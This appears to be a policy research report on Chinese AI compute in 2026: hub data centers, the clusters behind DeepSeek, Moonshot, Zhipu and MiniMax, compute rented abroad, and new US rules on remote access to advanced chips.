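Private and state infrastructure are sometimes hard to separate. In 2026, Alibaba and the state-owned operator China Telecom opened a data center in Shaoguan, the designated data center cluster of the Guangdong hub. It has 10,000 Zhenwu chips, designed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, and the companies plan to expand it to 100,000. Alibaba wants to sell the computing power to business customers.

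The national monitoring system covers Shaoguan, so the government can probably see this cluster, though it may not be able to see an Alibaba data center elsewhere. It is less clear who would declare the cluster, since Alibaba and China Telecom could both list the chips, or each could leave them to the other. A declaration would need a simple rule, such as requiring the chips' owner to report them, and the partners would have to disclose who owns them.

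Envision, a private green-energy company, opened a campus in Ulanqab on 6 August 2026. Envision supplies the building and the power, and the state planned the hub and the network around it. Envision says the campus "supports" a million GPUs and has a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts (Global Times, 2026).

A million is the number of chips the finished campus could power, at 2 kilowatts each, and is very unlikely to be the number installed. A million Ascend 910Cs would be more than Huawei had made by the end of 2025, and would equal 810,000 H100e, at least a third of all the AI compute on the mainland. Envision also doesn't say who will own the chips. If a state declared its data centers by capacity, it would list this campus among the largest in the world, perhaps years before it was full, while counting its chips might show that only a few buildings were in use.

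### What the companies report to the government

The clearest evidence of reporting to the government concerns the H200. In December 2025 the NDRC and MIIT called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they expected to need and for what purpose, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The officials also considered requiring the companies to show that they were investing in Chinese accelerators. James reported that the government has since decided on imports case by case. It should therefore have a record of the buyer, quantity and stated use of every H200 that entered the mainland legally.

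These records would be unusually useful for a declaration because the Chinese and US governments could compare their lists. American licenses also name the buyer and the quantity, and Nvidia knows what it shipped. But the H200s that have arrived amount to at most 89,000 H100e, while the five companies hold several hundred thousand H100e. For the A800s, H800s and H20s, which make up most of the companies' legal imports, the Chinese government would need customs data or the companies' own inventories.

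An import permit also doesn't show where a chip is now or which others it is connected to. It is unclear whether the companies regularly report their clusters to any ministry, and no published rule seems to require a list of chips by site. The government could probably obtain such a list quickly, since officials who can make ByteDance cancel an order and leave its chips in Hong Kong can presumably also make it report what it has at each site.

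## The compute behind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other model developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are among China's leading AI developers outside the large technology companies. Each probably trains its models on thousands or low tens of thousands of chips. Zhipu and MiniMax have rented nearly all of their compute, and Moonshot appears to rent most of what it uses. DeepSeek reportedly has a data center in Inner Mongolia. The evidence is uneven because much of it comes from unnamed sources or from US officials who have not published their proof.

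| Developer | Training | Serving users | Owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2,048 H800s for V3 (company); Blackwell chips for a later model (US official) | Huawei chips planned (press) | Apparently DeepSeek |
| Moonshot | Nvidia chips, including Blackwells, for Kimi K3 (press, US official) | Largely H20s (press) | Chinese cloud companies, possibly others |
| Zhipu | Cloud compute (listing documents); Huawei chips for GLM-5.2 (press) | Not known | Chinese cloud companies; unclear for its new site |
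| MiniMax | Cloud compute (listing documents) | Cloud compute (listing documents) | Chinese and Singaporean cloud companies |

### DeepSeek and the Blackwell allegation

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The chip-hours it reported would keep that many chips busy for 57 days. DeepSeek may have bought the whole cluster legally before the US rules of October 2023. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the cluster equals about 0.1 percent of the AI compute in mainland China at the end of 2025.

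The hardware behind DeepSeek's next major model is in dispute. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). US rules bar the sale of these chips, which include the B300, to China. The official said they were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, and that the US government expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of them from the model. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips.

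Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the circumstances, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

The news site The Information had already reported that DeepSeek was smuggling chips to train its next model, which gives the claim some support, although both accounts could come from the same people. The official expected the model within about a week, but V4 came out in April, so the official's knowledge of DeepSeek's plans was imperfect. The prediction that DeepSeek would hide the evidence also makes the claim hard to test, since finding no trace of Blackwells would not contradict it.

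DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the amount of data, learning rates and batch sizes used in pre-training, but not the type or number of chips. DeepSeek did test one important piece of software, which lets chips exchange data while they compute, on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. The reported speedups are for inference and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning. They suggest that Huawei chips can serve V4 efficiently, but they are weak evidence about pre-training.

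The report does contain enough to estimate the size of the run. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb for training, this took

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

or about a tenth of the example run of 10^26. Over 100 days, it would need about 2,800 H100s at 40 percent utilization or 4,500 at 25 percent. If the US official is right about the Blackwells, 1,100 to 1,800 B300s could have done the same work, which is between 140 and 230 standard servers with eight chips each. The estimate leaves out the extra cost of long texts and everything after pre-training, so the real number was probably higher.

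Even so, the cluster could have been very small compared with the region's total computing capacity. Compute equal to 2,800 H100s was 1 percent of Inner Mongolia's intelligent computing in May 2026. DeepSeek considers V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best American models on reasoning benchmarks.

### DeepSeek's planned site in Ulanqab

Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wants a far larger data center, of roughly 1 gigawatt, in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) gives late 2027 or early 2028 as the target for partial operation. DeepSeek therefore cannot have trained V4 there, and the data center the US official mentioned must be another building. DeepSeek has not acknowledged the project, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, and all the reports rely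 on unnamed people.

Bloomberg later reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, presumably the same one. According to TechNode, the company intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them. Each chip has a rated speed of 1 PFLOPS at FP8, according to Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, so the order would amount to

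160,000 × 1 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 81,000 H100e

This is the same as Epoch's estimate for Huawei's own data center in Horinger. The conversion to H100e understates the order's value for inference, because each chip has 144 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4 terabytes a second, somewhat faster than an H100. The order would still fill only part of the site, since 1 gigawatt could power about 480,000 H100e at the Horinger data center's efficiency.

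Huawei could take more than a year to fill DeepSeek's order, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. Shortages of memory and other parts could limit production of the 950DT to the low hundreds of thousands this year, and other customers want the chips too. Only the chips in DeepSeek's order that Huawei has already made should count toward China's current stock.

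If the report is accurate, DeepSeek would rather train on other chips, even though Huawei designed the 950DT for training as well as inference. DeepSeek has used Nvidia chips for training in the past. A declaration could therefore show a huge DeepSeek site full of Chinese chips while the company trained its models on a much smaller Nvidia cluster elsewhere.

### What Zhipu and MiniMax told investors

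Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses are better evidence than press reports because companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors. ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* reviewed the compute disclosures in both.

MiniMax has no training clusters of its own and calls this a "light-asset" strategy. Its prospectus lists cloud suppliers under code letters. Five are Chinese, two are based in Singapore and one is incorporated in both countries, but a supplier's nationality does not show where its chips are.

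Zhipu bought some hardware in its early years. Computing equipment vendors were among its largest suppliers in 2022 and 2023, but by 2025 its top five suppliers were all cloud providers. All the cloud suppliers it disclosed are Chinese. Zhipu also changed suppliers often, so a list of the chips it used one year could be mostly wrong the next. One of its largest customers in 2025 was almost certainly the state-owned operator China Telecom's branch in Ningxia, one of the eight hubs. Hubs may therefore run Zhipu's models even if Zhipu trains them elsewhere.

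The listing documents also give the two companies' spending on compute for research and development. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the cost of the final training runs, which produced the released models. They made the same comparison for OpenAI's 2024 spending, using Epoch's earlier estimates. The last column of the table shows how many H800s each total could rent for a full year at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the analysis's main price range.

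| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | H800s rented all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 5,400–10,700 |
| Zhipu | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8,200–16,400 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 190,000–380,000 |

Together, the two Chinese companies could have rented at most about 27,000 H800s for research, little more than 1 percent of the compute in mainland China at the end of 2025. The Zhipu figure covers only fees for outside compute services, not any hardware the company owned. The figures also exclude chips used to serve users.

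Compute was one of MiniMax's largest research costs. The company spent $189 million on all research and development in 2024, but the figure for its compute spending covers a period that includes only one quarter of that year, so compute's exact share is unclear.

To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took the number of operations each model needed, mostly from Epoch's database, and converted it into money:

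cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

They used the H800's peak speed at FP16 unless a developer said it trained at FP8. For pre-training, they assumed that the chips achieved 15 to 35 percent of peak speed. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization, price and, where a developer had disclosed too little, the number of operations. They compared each year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later, because companies pay for research compute some months before they release a model.

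The same formula gives a cost of about $25 million for V4-Pro's pre-training, assuming 25 percent utilization and a price of $2.25 an hour. A year of final runs cost Zhipu about $27 million and MiniMax about $32 million.

The shares are given with decimals but are not that precise. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent. The article also gives two ranges for utilization in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in its main text and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. With the lower range, reinforcement learning would cost about two to five times as much.

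The broad result is more robust: at all three companies, most research compute went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Developers can do much of this work on small clusters at different sites. Inspectors who looked only for a cluster that could complete a large training run would miss most of the compute that made the run possible.

If DeepSeek's final training run also took 10 to 23 percent of its research compute, it would need the equivalent of about 3,400 to 13,000 H100s running all year to develop a model like V4-Pro. This estimate is rough because DeepSeek may spend its compute quite differently, but it suggests that a developer close to the frontier can work with less than 1 percent of the compute in mainland China.

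### Zhipu's 1-gigawatt site

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Zhipu had completed a 1-gigawatt data center that used only Chinese chips. Investors welcomed the project, and Zhipu's shares rose 37% (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*). Such a site would be a sharp break from the rented compute described in its prospectus.

The report probably describes a real site, but most of the site seems to be empty. The data center had only begun partial operation. Xataka's *La startup china de IA que lanzó el sorprendente modelo GLM-5.2* puts at least 10,000 Chinese chips there. If these are Ascend 910Cs, they have about as much computing power as 8,100 H100s and would draw about 17 megawatts at Horinger's efficiency, less than 2 percent of the site's planned power. Filling the site would take close to 600,000 910Cs, about as many as Huawei reportedly planned to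 make in 2026.

The 10,000 figure may not refer to this site. The Standard's *Zhipu AI's stocks surge 40pc on its Chinese-chip-powered data center* instead mentions several other clusters that Zhipu has built or operates, each with more than 10,000 chips. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so one of them probably misread it. Several such clusters would give Zhipu at least two or three times as much compute as one.

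Ownership is unclear too. Oladimeji wrote that Zhipu was operating part of a 1-gigawatt data center, which could mean that only part of Zhipu's site was running or that Zhipu was one of several tenants. Zhipu has not disclosed the site's location or chip supplier. Without the location, outsiders cannot tell whether the site is in a hub or whether the national platform monitors it.

Zhipu has a strong reason to use Chinese chips because the US government put it on the Entity List in January 2025, which prevents it from buying Nvidia chips legally. Xataka reports that Zhipu trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Huawei Ascends. If so, a developer can now train a competitive model on Chinese hardware, but the claim doesn't establish how many chips the run used or who owned them.

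Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI models, said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Outlook Business. If those were all 910Cs and ran a single job at 40 percent utilization, they could complete the example run of 10^26 operations in 72 days. The cluster might then be more capable than any that Zhipu or MiniMax has disclosed, but the chip type is a guess and the cluster's owner is unknown.

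### Moonshot's suppliers and Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot trained the 2.8-trillion-parameter model partly on Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to a report by The Information summarized in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. No single supplier had enough of these chips, so Moonshot combined capacity from at least two Chinese cloud companies. Its engineers then improved the connections between the data centers.

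This would be an exception to the pattern 周 and colleagues expected, in which frontier developers keep all their chips in one building or at least one city. But the distance between Moonshot's data centers is unknown, and they may well be close together. The number of chips is also unknown. K3's total compute cannot be estimated as V4's can, because the amount of training data and the number of parameters the model uses per token are not known.

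That July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with GB300s, which combine Blackwell chips with an Nvidia processor, and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). His account and The Information's could both be true, since a Chinese cloud company can run a data center in Thailand. In that case, some of the same chips would fall into different pools, one defined by the supplier's nationality and the other by location.

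*Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports on documents that Bloomberg obtained in November. They describe an August deal to rent 32 B300 servers to Moonshot for 432 million yuan ($64.8 million). The servers are in Qingyang, the data center cluster in the Gansu hub. Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that describes itself as a distributor of DJI drones, owns them. It bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, using a 200 million yuan bank loan secured by the servers and its contract with Moonshot.

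Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it had no business relationship with the owner and had not taken part in the financing. Its name disappeared from the records after Bloomberg asked for comment, possibly because someone corrected an error or wanted to hide the deal. The owner may also have exaggerated its link to a famous customer to get a loan. Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had a US export license for the chips.

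At eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 B300s, or 640 H100e, about 0.6 percent of the compute Qingyang had at the end of 2025. The contract came after K3's release, so these servers cannot have trained it. They could have served its users or supported work on K4, the much larger successor that Moonshot reportedly plans.

Moonshot relies heavily on H20s to serve K3, according to Asianet Newsable. This makes sense because the H20 has plenty of fast memory. Moonshot recommends that companies hosting the model themselves connect at least 64 chips, so even one copy of K3 is too large for an ordinary eight-chip server.

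### The shortage of 2026

All of these developers ran short of compute in 2026. Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscriptions by more than 30 percent on 12 February. Nine days later, after releasing its GLM-5 model, it publicly appealed to Chinese and foreign chip suppliers for help, Lv and Zhang reported in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*.

By April the shortage had spread to the large technology companies. Caixin Global's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reported that model developers and cloud companies were limiting access and raising prices. An AI-generated digest on the same page, which is a weaker source than the article itself, gives these examples:

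- Zhipu had cut sales of its coding plan to 20 percent of their earlier level in January, and it refunded some users in April.
- Alibaba stopped selling its basic coding package. Over the Spring Festival its Qwen unit had suspended less important work so that it could use the chips for its models.
- ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu set quotas on their cloud services.
- DeepSeek had an outage of nearly 12 hours in late March.

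The main cause was the spread of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly. Zhipu's chief executive said agents could use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. In July, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers within 48 hours of releasing K3. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) attributes this to a rush of users that strained Moonshot's computing capacity.

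The shortage makes it unlikely that Moonshot or Zhipu had a large hidden reserve of chips suitable for inference. A developer with tens of thousands of spare accelerators would hardly refuse new customers just after a successful launch. Prices also suggest that chips were scarce. The rent in the Qingyang documents is about four and a half times the going US rate, by Bloomberg's estimate. Some of that premium presumably covers the legal risk, but buyers with easy access to other Blackwells would not pay it.

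However, rationing does not show how many chips a company has, because demand can exceed even a large stock. A company may also reserve chips for training while its customers wait, as Alibaba did, so a company short of inference capacity may still have a large training cluster. DeepSeek's outage may have had some other cause.

The shortage is also consistent with an estimate of 2 million H100e in the country, since many of those chips are in places or forms that these developers cannot easily use. Chinese servers large enough for frontier models took up to six months to deliver, according to Asianet Newsable. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. If that is even roughly correct, Chinese developers would run short of compute long before their American competitors.

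### Why developers that rent are hard to place

A declaration that lists chips by owner would miss some of the most important users. MiniMax would have no chips to declare, even though it spent $141 million on research compute in a year. The chips it uses would be listed under its cloud suppliers, mixed with those that serve banks, shops and other AI developers. If the suppliers in Singapore kept their chips there, a Chinese declaration that lists chips by location would also omit them.

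If the documents are accurate, the servers in Qingyang would raise all of these problems at once, because they are located in a national hub, owned by a drone distributor whose name would mean nothing to a foreign inspector, and used by one of China's strongest AI developers. The national platform covers Qingyang and may receive data on the building's workload, but public descriptions of the platform do not mention the names of users. A declaration would need rental contracts to connect the chips to Moonshot, and the parties disagree about whether a contract exists.

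Renting also lets a developer split a large training run across chips from several owners. If a declaration covered only clusters of at least 10,000 chips, a developer could rent 6,000 chips from each of two cloud companies and train one model on all 12,000, and neither company would have to report its cluster. According to The Information's account of K3, Moonshot has already combined chips from more than one supplier, though because it was short of chips, not to avoid a rule.

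Size alone is a poor guide to importance. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Huawei chips would have 18 to 29 times the compute needed to pre-train V4-Pro in 100 days, but DeepSeek would use them to answer users' questions. A list ordered by size would put them near the top and might omit the cluster that trained V4-Pro. Hub totals are even less informative. Adding or removing 3,000 H100s would barely change Inner Mongolia's total, but a developer with those chips could produce a model a few months behind the frontier.

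Small clusters may become less important as training runs grow. The example run of 10^26 operations takes ten times as much compute as V4-Pro's pre-training, and Moonshot is already looking for more Blackwells for K4. A cluster of 30,000 H100s is harder to assemble from small suppliers than one of 3,000, and its electricity use makes it much harder to hide.

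## Compute rented outside China

Chinese companies probably use between 600,000 and 1 million H100e in data centers outside the mainland, though the true figure could be almost twice that. These estimates are weak because the cloud companies don't publish their numbers. The two rental deals with a reported chip count total about 43,000 H100e, and much of the remaining estimate depends on guesses about one ByteDance cluster in Malaysia. US rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 may reduce this capacity within months.

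### King's upper and lower bounds

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) tried to establish the most compute Chinese companies could be renting and how much reporters had found them renting. For the upper bound, she started with Epoch AI's estimate of all AI chips sold worldwide and subtracted those that Chinese companies could not be renting.

| Step | H100e left |
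|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | 20 million |
| Without sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services | 16 million |
| Without the compute that US frontier developers use | 11 million |
| Upper bound | 9 million |

The third line excludes data centers that opened as late as May 2026. King assumed that a new site needs three to six months of testing, so its chips could already be among those sold by the end of 2025. The last 2 million presumably belong to Nvidia's smaller customers. Epoch groups these customers as "Other", and some of them don't rent out chips.

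Nine million is far too high to be realistic, as King acknowledges. It includes the chips that Google and Microsoft use for their own products and those that banks, universities and startups all over the world rent. If Chinese companies used all of it, they would be renting more than four times the compute installed in mainland China.

King bases her lower bound of about 670,000 H100e on journalists' reports of Chinese companies renting US chips. She thinks the true figure is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. However, the number of chips in use may be below even this bound, because reports of cloud deals often give the planned size of a cluster.

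According to King, renting 670,000 H100e could increase China's AI compute by more than 60 percent. That implies a domestic stock of about 1.1 million H100e, which is close to Epoch's early count without smuggled chips. The country probably has 2 million H100e, in which case renting would add about a third.

### What drives ChinaTalk's estimate

Aqib Zakaria, writing for ChinaTalk, reached a median estimate of 1.03 million H100e, about 50 percent higher than King's lower bound. He gave each known project a range of possible sizes and ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges. The projects include clusters that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have built or rented in Southeast Asia, and data centers in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia that appear in tender documents and press reports. He then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered deals.

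Southeast Asia contributes most of the total, and the largest uncertainty comes from a cluster that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. The research firm SemiAnalysis considers ByteDance Oracle's largest customer. In one forecast for 2026, the two companies' largest cluster in Southeast Asia, presumably the one in Johor, reaches perhaps 250,000 B300-equivalents, or 625,000 H100e. That is about 60 percent of Zakaria's median and nearly as much as King's lower bound.

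The forecast describes what the cluster might become. If Zakaria or King counted it at close to its planned size, the million H100e that Chinese companies supposedly used at the end of 2025 includes many chips that weren't yet running.

King counts only rented compute, while Zakaria also includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so Zakaria's estimate should be higher even without the multiplier. Both estimates rely on much the same news reports, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that either is right.

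Zakaria's range for remote access, 600,000 to 1.8 million, is probably too narrow, since the multiplier for undiscovered deals is a guess. The range spans only a factor of three, compared with seven for smuggled chips, even though he calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". He asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. He had also heard many stories of Chinese customers asking smaller cloud companies for chips, but could not find out how many of those companies agreed.

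Nick Corvino's count of Chinese AI workloads, also for ChinaTalk, doesn't narrow the range either. He considered any total between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100e plausible. Subtracting Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China leaves between 100,000 and 3.8 million H100e for chips abroad.

### The known deals

Only a few arrangements are public enough to describe individually. The table counts chips by user and converts each Blackwell chip to 2.5 H100e.

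| User and place | Chips | H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance with Oracle, Johor | No confirmed count | Up to 625,000 forecast | Share in operation unknown |
| ByteDance through Aolani, Southeast Asia | No confirmed count | Perhaps 29,000 or more | Chip supply uncertain, loan on hold |
| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Contract from December 2025; number running unknown |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | 5,800 | In use by November 2025 |

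DayOne, a Singapore company that is expanding its data centers in Johor, earned 69 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from one customer, according to 황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*. Reuters presumes that the customer is ByteDance. If so, ByteDance already pays for a lot of data center space, but DayOne's revenue does not show how many chips are in it. In October DayOne secured another $3.67 billion of financing to expand in Johor, so some of its planned capacity there has not been built yet.

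ByteDance could withdraw from its deal with Aolani, a Singapore cloud company, according to Sözcü's *Nvidia'dan kriz yaratacak hamle*, a Turkish account of a Financial Times report. The article also reports that banks have suspended a planned $500 million loan because Aolani may not get its Nvidia chips. The INF Tech deal implies a price of roughly $43,000 per Blackwell chip, including the rest of the server, so the loan would buy about 11,500 chips, or 29,000 H100e. The full plan may be larger, since a loan usually covers only part of a project, but none of it should count as operating capacity.

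Tencent's deal with a Japanese cloud provider is worth $1.2 billion, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). That is $80,000 per chip, nearly twice the price in Indonesia, presumably because the deal covers several years of rent, electricity and service.

The best-documented deal involves INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes 32 GB200 systems worth up to $100 million. Each system has 72 chips, for a total of 2,304. The Indonesian operator bought them only after it had found INF Tech as a customer, so without INF Tech the chips would probably not have gone to Indonesia.

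Chinese companies have also reserved capacity years ahead. Tan writes that much of the compute under construction in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers on five- to seven-year contracts. Adding up such contracts would give a good estimate of how much compute the companies wanted, but not of how much they can use today. The gap between the two has widened since November, because sellers now need new buyers for thousands of B300s intended for data centers with Chinese customers, as Leon reported in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*.

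### Whether distance prevents training

Zakaria writes in ChinaTalk that Chinese developers probably can't use the overseas pool for large-scale training "due to latency requirements." A reader replied that the distance between China and the data center should not matter, and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle.

The chips in a cluster need fast links to each other, but the developer's office can be anywhere. Johor is about 4,500 kilometers from Beijing, so a signal takes at least 45 milliseconds to make the round trip through fiber. An engineer who starts a training job and checks on it the next morning won't notice the delay.

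The developer does have to send the training data and bring back the finished model. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token that is 132 terabytes, which takes 29 hours over a 10-gigabit connection:

132 × 10^12 bytes × 8 ÷ 10^10 bits per second ≈ 106,000 seconds

Sending back the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, would take about 43 minutes. These delays are trivial for a run that lasts three months. Sözcü notes that Southeast Asia is also only four to six hours by air from Hong Kong, Shenzhen and Shanghai, so engineers can fly there if something breaks.

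Latency would be a problem if a developer tried to join chips in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia into one cluster. The million H100e therefore can't all be used for a single run, so the size of each site matters. A cluster of 625,000 H100e in Johor could handle more than 20 runs of 10^26 operations at once. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could finish one such run in 77 days if they are all at one site and operate at 40 percent of peak speed.

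INF Tech's cluster would need about 500 days for the same run. Tan considers 2,300 Blackwells enough to adapt frontier models, but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. That is roughly true for the largest American training runs. But DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have needed only 1,100 to 1,800 B300s for 100 days of pre-training, so a cluster of INF Tech's size could produce a model only months behind the frontier.

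The restrictions on user data probably constrain some work. A company that wants to train on its Chinese users' conversations, or serve those users from abroad, would have to send their data out of the country. Pre-training mostly uses public text, code and synthetic data, which the restrictions on user data do not cover. A developer could pre-train a model in Johor, then bring the parameters back to China and do any training that involves user data there.

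### Evidence of models trained abroad

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Telepolis names the model families as Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. Tan writes that the two companies "seem to have primarily relied" on such chips for their most advanced models. None of these reports links a specific model version to a specific site and number of chips, so they show that Chinese companies train models abroad but not on what scale.

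The companies' reactions to the new US rule are better evidence, since they had little to gain from admitting that they depended on foreign data centers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Zhipu had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times in early December, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Moonshot had warned that without overseas compute, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

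The Zhipu delay is surprising, because all the cloud suppliers named in its prospectus are Chinese, and Zhipu reportedly trained GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips. Zhipu may have started renting from foreign companies since the prospectus, or its Chinese suppliers may have kept some of their chips abroad all along.

Overseas chips matter more for frontier training than their share of total compute suggests, because many of them are Blackwells, which Chinese companies cannot legally buy for use at home. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and may now move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, which are already short of production capacity. In an October study cited by CNA and published before the new rule, the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end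 of 2027. That is similar to the share in Zakaria's count for the end of 2025.

### The law on remote access

For most of the time Chinese companies were building up this pool, they and their suppliers believed renting was legal. An October 2023 US rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule was not explicit about whether this covered a data center that only sold computing time to such a company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose among the largest importers of AI chips.

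Congress tried to settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote use of controlled chips as it does exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), went to the Banking Committee in December 2025, and the Senate had not passed the act by mid-November 2026. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

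In August 2026 two US senators introduced the China AI Power Report Act. According to Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes*, it would require a yearly, mostly public assessment of China's chips, data centers and computing capacity for three years. The bill would not restrict renting, but it could help to measure it.

BIS then issued its own rule without waiting for Congress. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect in November, sets a licensing threshold of roughly 760 H100s. Tencent's deal in Japan is about 50 times that threshold, and INF Tech's is about eight times. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single site or to "linked" data centers that share work, so a provider cannot avoid it just by dividing one cluster between two connected buildings.

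The rule also covers chips already in place. If a data center in Malaysia switches from a local customer to a Chinese one, the US government treats the change as a new transfer that may need a license. The rule covers indirect use too. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), suppliers have to consider both the data center's immediate customer and the companies for which that customer trains or provides models.

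Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any purpose, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies the US government has approved in advance.

BIS also says that some of the old rentals were never legal. According to WilmerHale, BIS claims that exporters already needed a license if a Chinese company was going to use more than half of a data center's compute, and it invites exporters who did not get one to report themselves. The INF Tech deal might be such a case if INF Tech uses most of the Indonesian site's compute. Six months earlier, Tan had called such arrangements "perfectly legal", and Morrison Foerster considers the new claim contestable. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has the authority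 for every part of the rule, because BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently believing it needed a new law.

Existing providers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license, but one cloud executive told the Financial Times that companies had received no clear instructions on how to apply. BIS says it will consider applications case by case, so nobody yet knows how much of the pool will survive. Sellers have acted faster than the regulators. In mid-November, NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that Nvidia would no longer sell to companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers. Leon reports that sellers have since begun to cut off cloud companies that rent even one chip to Chinese customers, and that Nvidia has paused server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

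Chinese companies can still lease data centers inside the United States because the rule applies to exports, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Tan thinks some probably rent there already but prefer other countries, where US intelligence agencies have less access.

The other gap is the exemption for recommender systems, which matters most to ByteDance because its apps depend on them. A data center qualifies only if its Chinese customers use it solely for recommender systems, and the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. But a cluster that ranks videos can look the same from outside as one that trains a language model, so the exemption relies on what the customer and the data center's owner report.

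### Who would declare a rented chip

A declaration could list rented chips by location, owner or user, and the choice often changes which country reports them.

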